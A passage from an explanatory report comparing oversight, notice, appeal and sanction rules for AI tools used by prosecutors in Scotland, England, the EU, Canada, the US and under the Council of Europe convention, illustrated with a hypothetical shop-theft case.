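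The convention covers AI used by public authorities and exempts activities that protect national security, but not ordinary law enforcement, so it applies to prosecution tools. States must provide for oversight and manage the risks. People significantly affected must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest a decision.

Each state can choose how to do this, and the parties report to one another. No international court hears complaints from individuals under the convention, so the woman accused of theft would still depend on national law.

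### The promises and duties side by side

| | COPFS | CPS letter tool | EU AI Act (high-risk tools) | UK Playbook and transparency standard | Canada's directive | US memorandum | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named overseer | Qualified staff, "where necessary" | Staff who review and approve; a named owner | Competent people assigned by the deployer | Owner named in the record | A person decides at the top two levels | Agency assigns oversight | Left to states |
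| Power to override | Implied | Staff edit the draft | Yes, and to stop the system | Advised | Yes, at the top two levels | Yes | Left to states |
| Training | Continuous | Training and a user guide | Yes | Advised | Yes, at higher levels | Yes | Encouraged |
| Testing before use | Legal and rights assessment | Done, results unpublished | Yes, by the provider | Advised | Yes | Yes | Where appropriate |
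| Monitoring | Regular tests; benefits tracked | Audits | Yes, with logs | Advised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public record | Scottish AI Register | Published | Restricted for law enforcement | Required by policy | Impact assessment | Yearly inventory | Left to states |
| Notice to the person | General information "where appropriate" | None stated | General information, with exceptions | None | Yes | No separate duty | Enough to contest a decision |
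| Appeal | No separate route | Ordinary complaints | Complaint to the regulator | Record describes the route | Yes | Human review where appropriate | Yes, through national law |
| Sanction | Internal | Internal | Fines, if national law allows | None | Internal | Agency must stop using the tool | None for the office |

*What each promise or rule provides*

COPFS and the CPS compare fairly well on training and public records. They are weakest in the last three rows, which cover what a person outside the service can learn or do. The EU has the strongest sanction but gives the accused little notice, while Canada gives more notice but has a weaker sanction.

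### One theft in six places

Suppose the theft tool misses a line in the guard's statement saying that the woman came back from her car and offered to pay, which suggests she had forgotten. The tool recommends a charge, and the prosecutor accepts the recommendation.

In Latvia, the prosecutor must tell the defendant's lawyer and the court that AI was involved. From December 2027, the prosecutor's office would probably also have to keep the tool's logs and train the people who oversee it, and the defendant's lawyer could complain to the regulator. In Germany, the constitution requires a human decision, and the case file must record any AI used in the investigation. But if German prosecutors don't count as a judicial authority, the AI Act's duties depend on whether the tool evaluates evidence, assesses the defendant's past offending or profiles her.

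In England, *The Code for Crown Prosecutors* gives the decision to a prosecutor, and government policy would require the CPS to publish a record of an AI tool. A lawyer could find out that the tool exists, but not whether anyone had used it in a client's case. Scotland would be similar, since COPFS's promises leave room for AI recommendations.

In Canada, whether the federal directive applies to a shop theft depends on where the shop is. The directive does not bind provincial prosecutors, who handle most thefts. Federal prosecutors handle them in the three northern territories, so a woman accused in Whitehorse might benefit from the directive, while one accused in Toronto would not. Even in Whitehorse, the government could argue that charging someone isn't an "administrative decision" and so falls outside the directive, because Canadian courts treat prosecutors' discretion as a special power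 and rarely review it.

In the United States, a county or city prosecutor would normally handle the case, so the federal memorandum would not apply. It could apply if the shop were on a military base, where federal prosecutors may bring the charge. The most detailed North American rules therefore do not cover most of the people a petty theft tool would affect.

In all six places, the quickest remedy is for her lawyer to read the guard's statement and show the missing line to the prosecutor.

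### How far do the reasons for the exemptions reach?

Secrecy protects ongoing investigations. If a register described how the police search phones, suspects could learn what to delete. This is a good reason to restrict entries about investigative tools, but a weaker one for a tool that recommends charges, because by the charging stage the suspect usually knows about the case and the police have collected most of the evidence.

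Some details of the theft tool would still need protection. If people learned that it always recommended dropping first offences under €50, a few might steal goods worth just under that. An office could withhold the threshold and still publish the tool's purpose, its error rate and a summary of the rights assessment. Prosecution services already publish the general factors they weigh before charging someone.

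The AI Act's rules on face recognition show that each use of AI can be recorded without giving up secrecy. When police use such a system to identify someone from existing footage, they must document each use in the police file and report their use every year. They must also give regulators access to the documentation, except for sensitive operational data. Lawmakers could have required the same for an AI recommendation to charge, and required notice to the defence once disclosure could no longer harm the investigation.

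Prosecutors' independence is the other main reason for caution. A government that wanted to protect a minister from prosecution could pressure a regulator to suspend the software that found the evidence. The Act partly addresses this by requiring supervisors to be independent and forbidding them to interfere with judicial authorities acting in their judicial capacity. That protection may not cover prosecutors who do not count as judicial authorities, who are also the most exposed to political pressure.

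But prosecutorial independence concerns decisions in particular cases, such as whom to charge, and a regulator can test a tool without interfering in those. For example, it could run the software on 400 closed theft files and count how often the software overlooked evidence for the defence.

Protecting prosecutors' independence can also be a reason for more outside scrutiny. In France, the Ministry of Justice, which is part of the government, develops AI tools for prosecutors. A ministry that chooses which passages of a file the software highlights could influence thousands of cases without giving an instruction in any of them. Prosecutors would struggle to detect this from individual files, but an independent regulator with access to the software's settings and test results would have a better chance.
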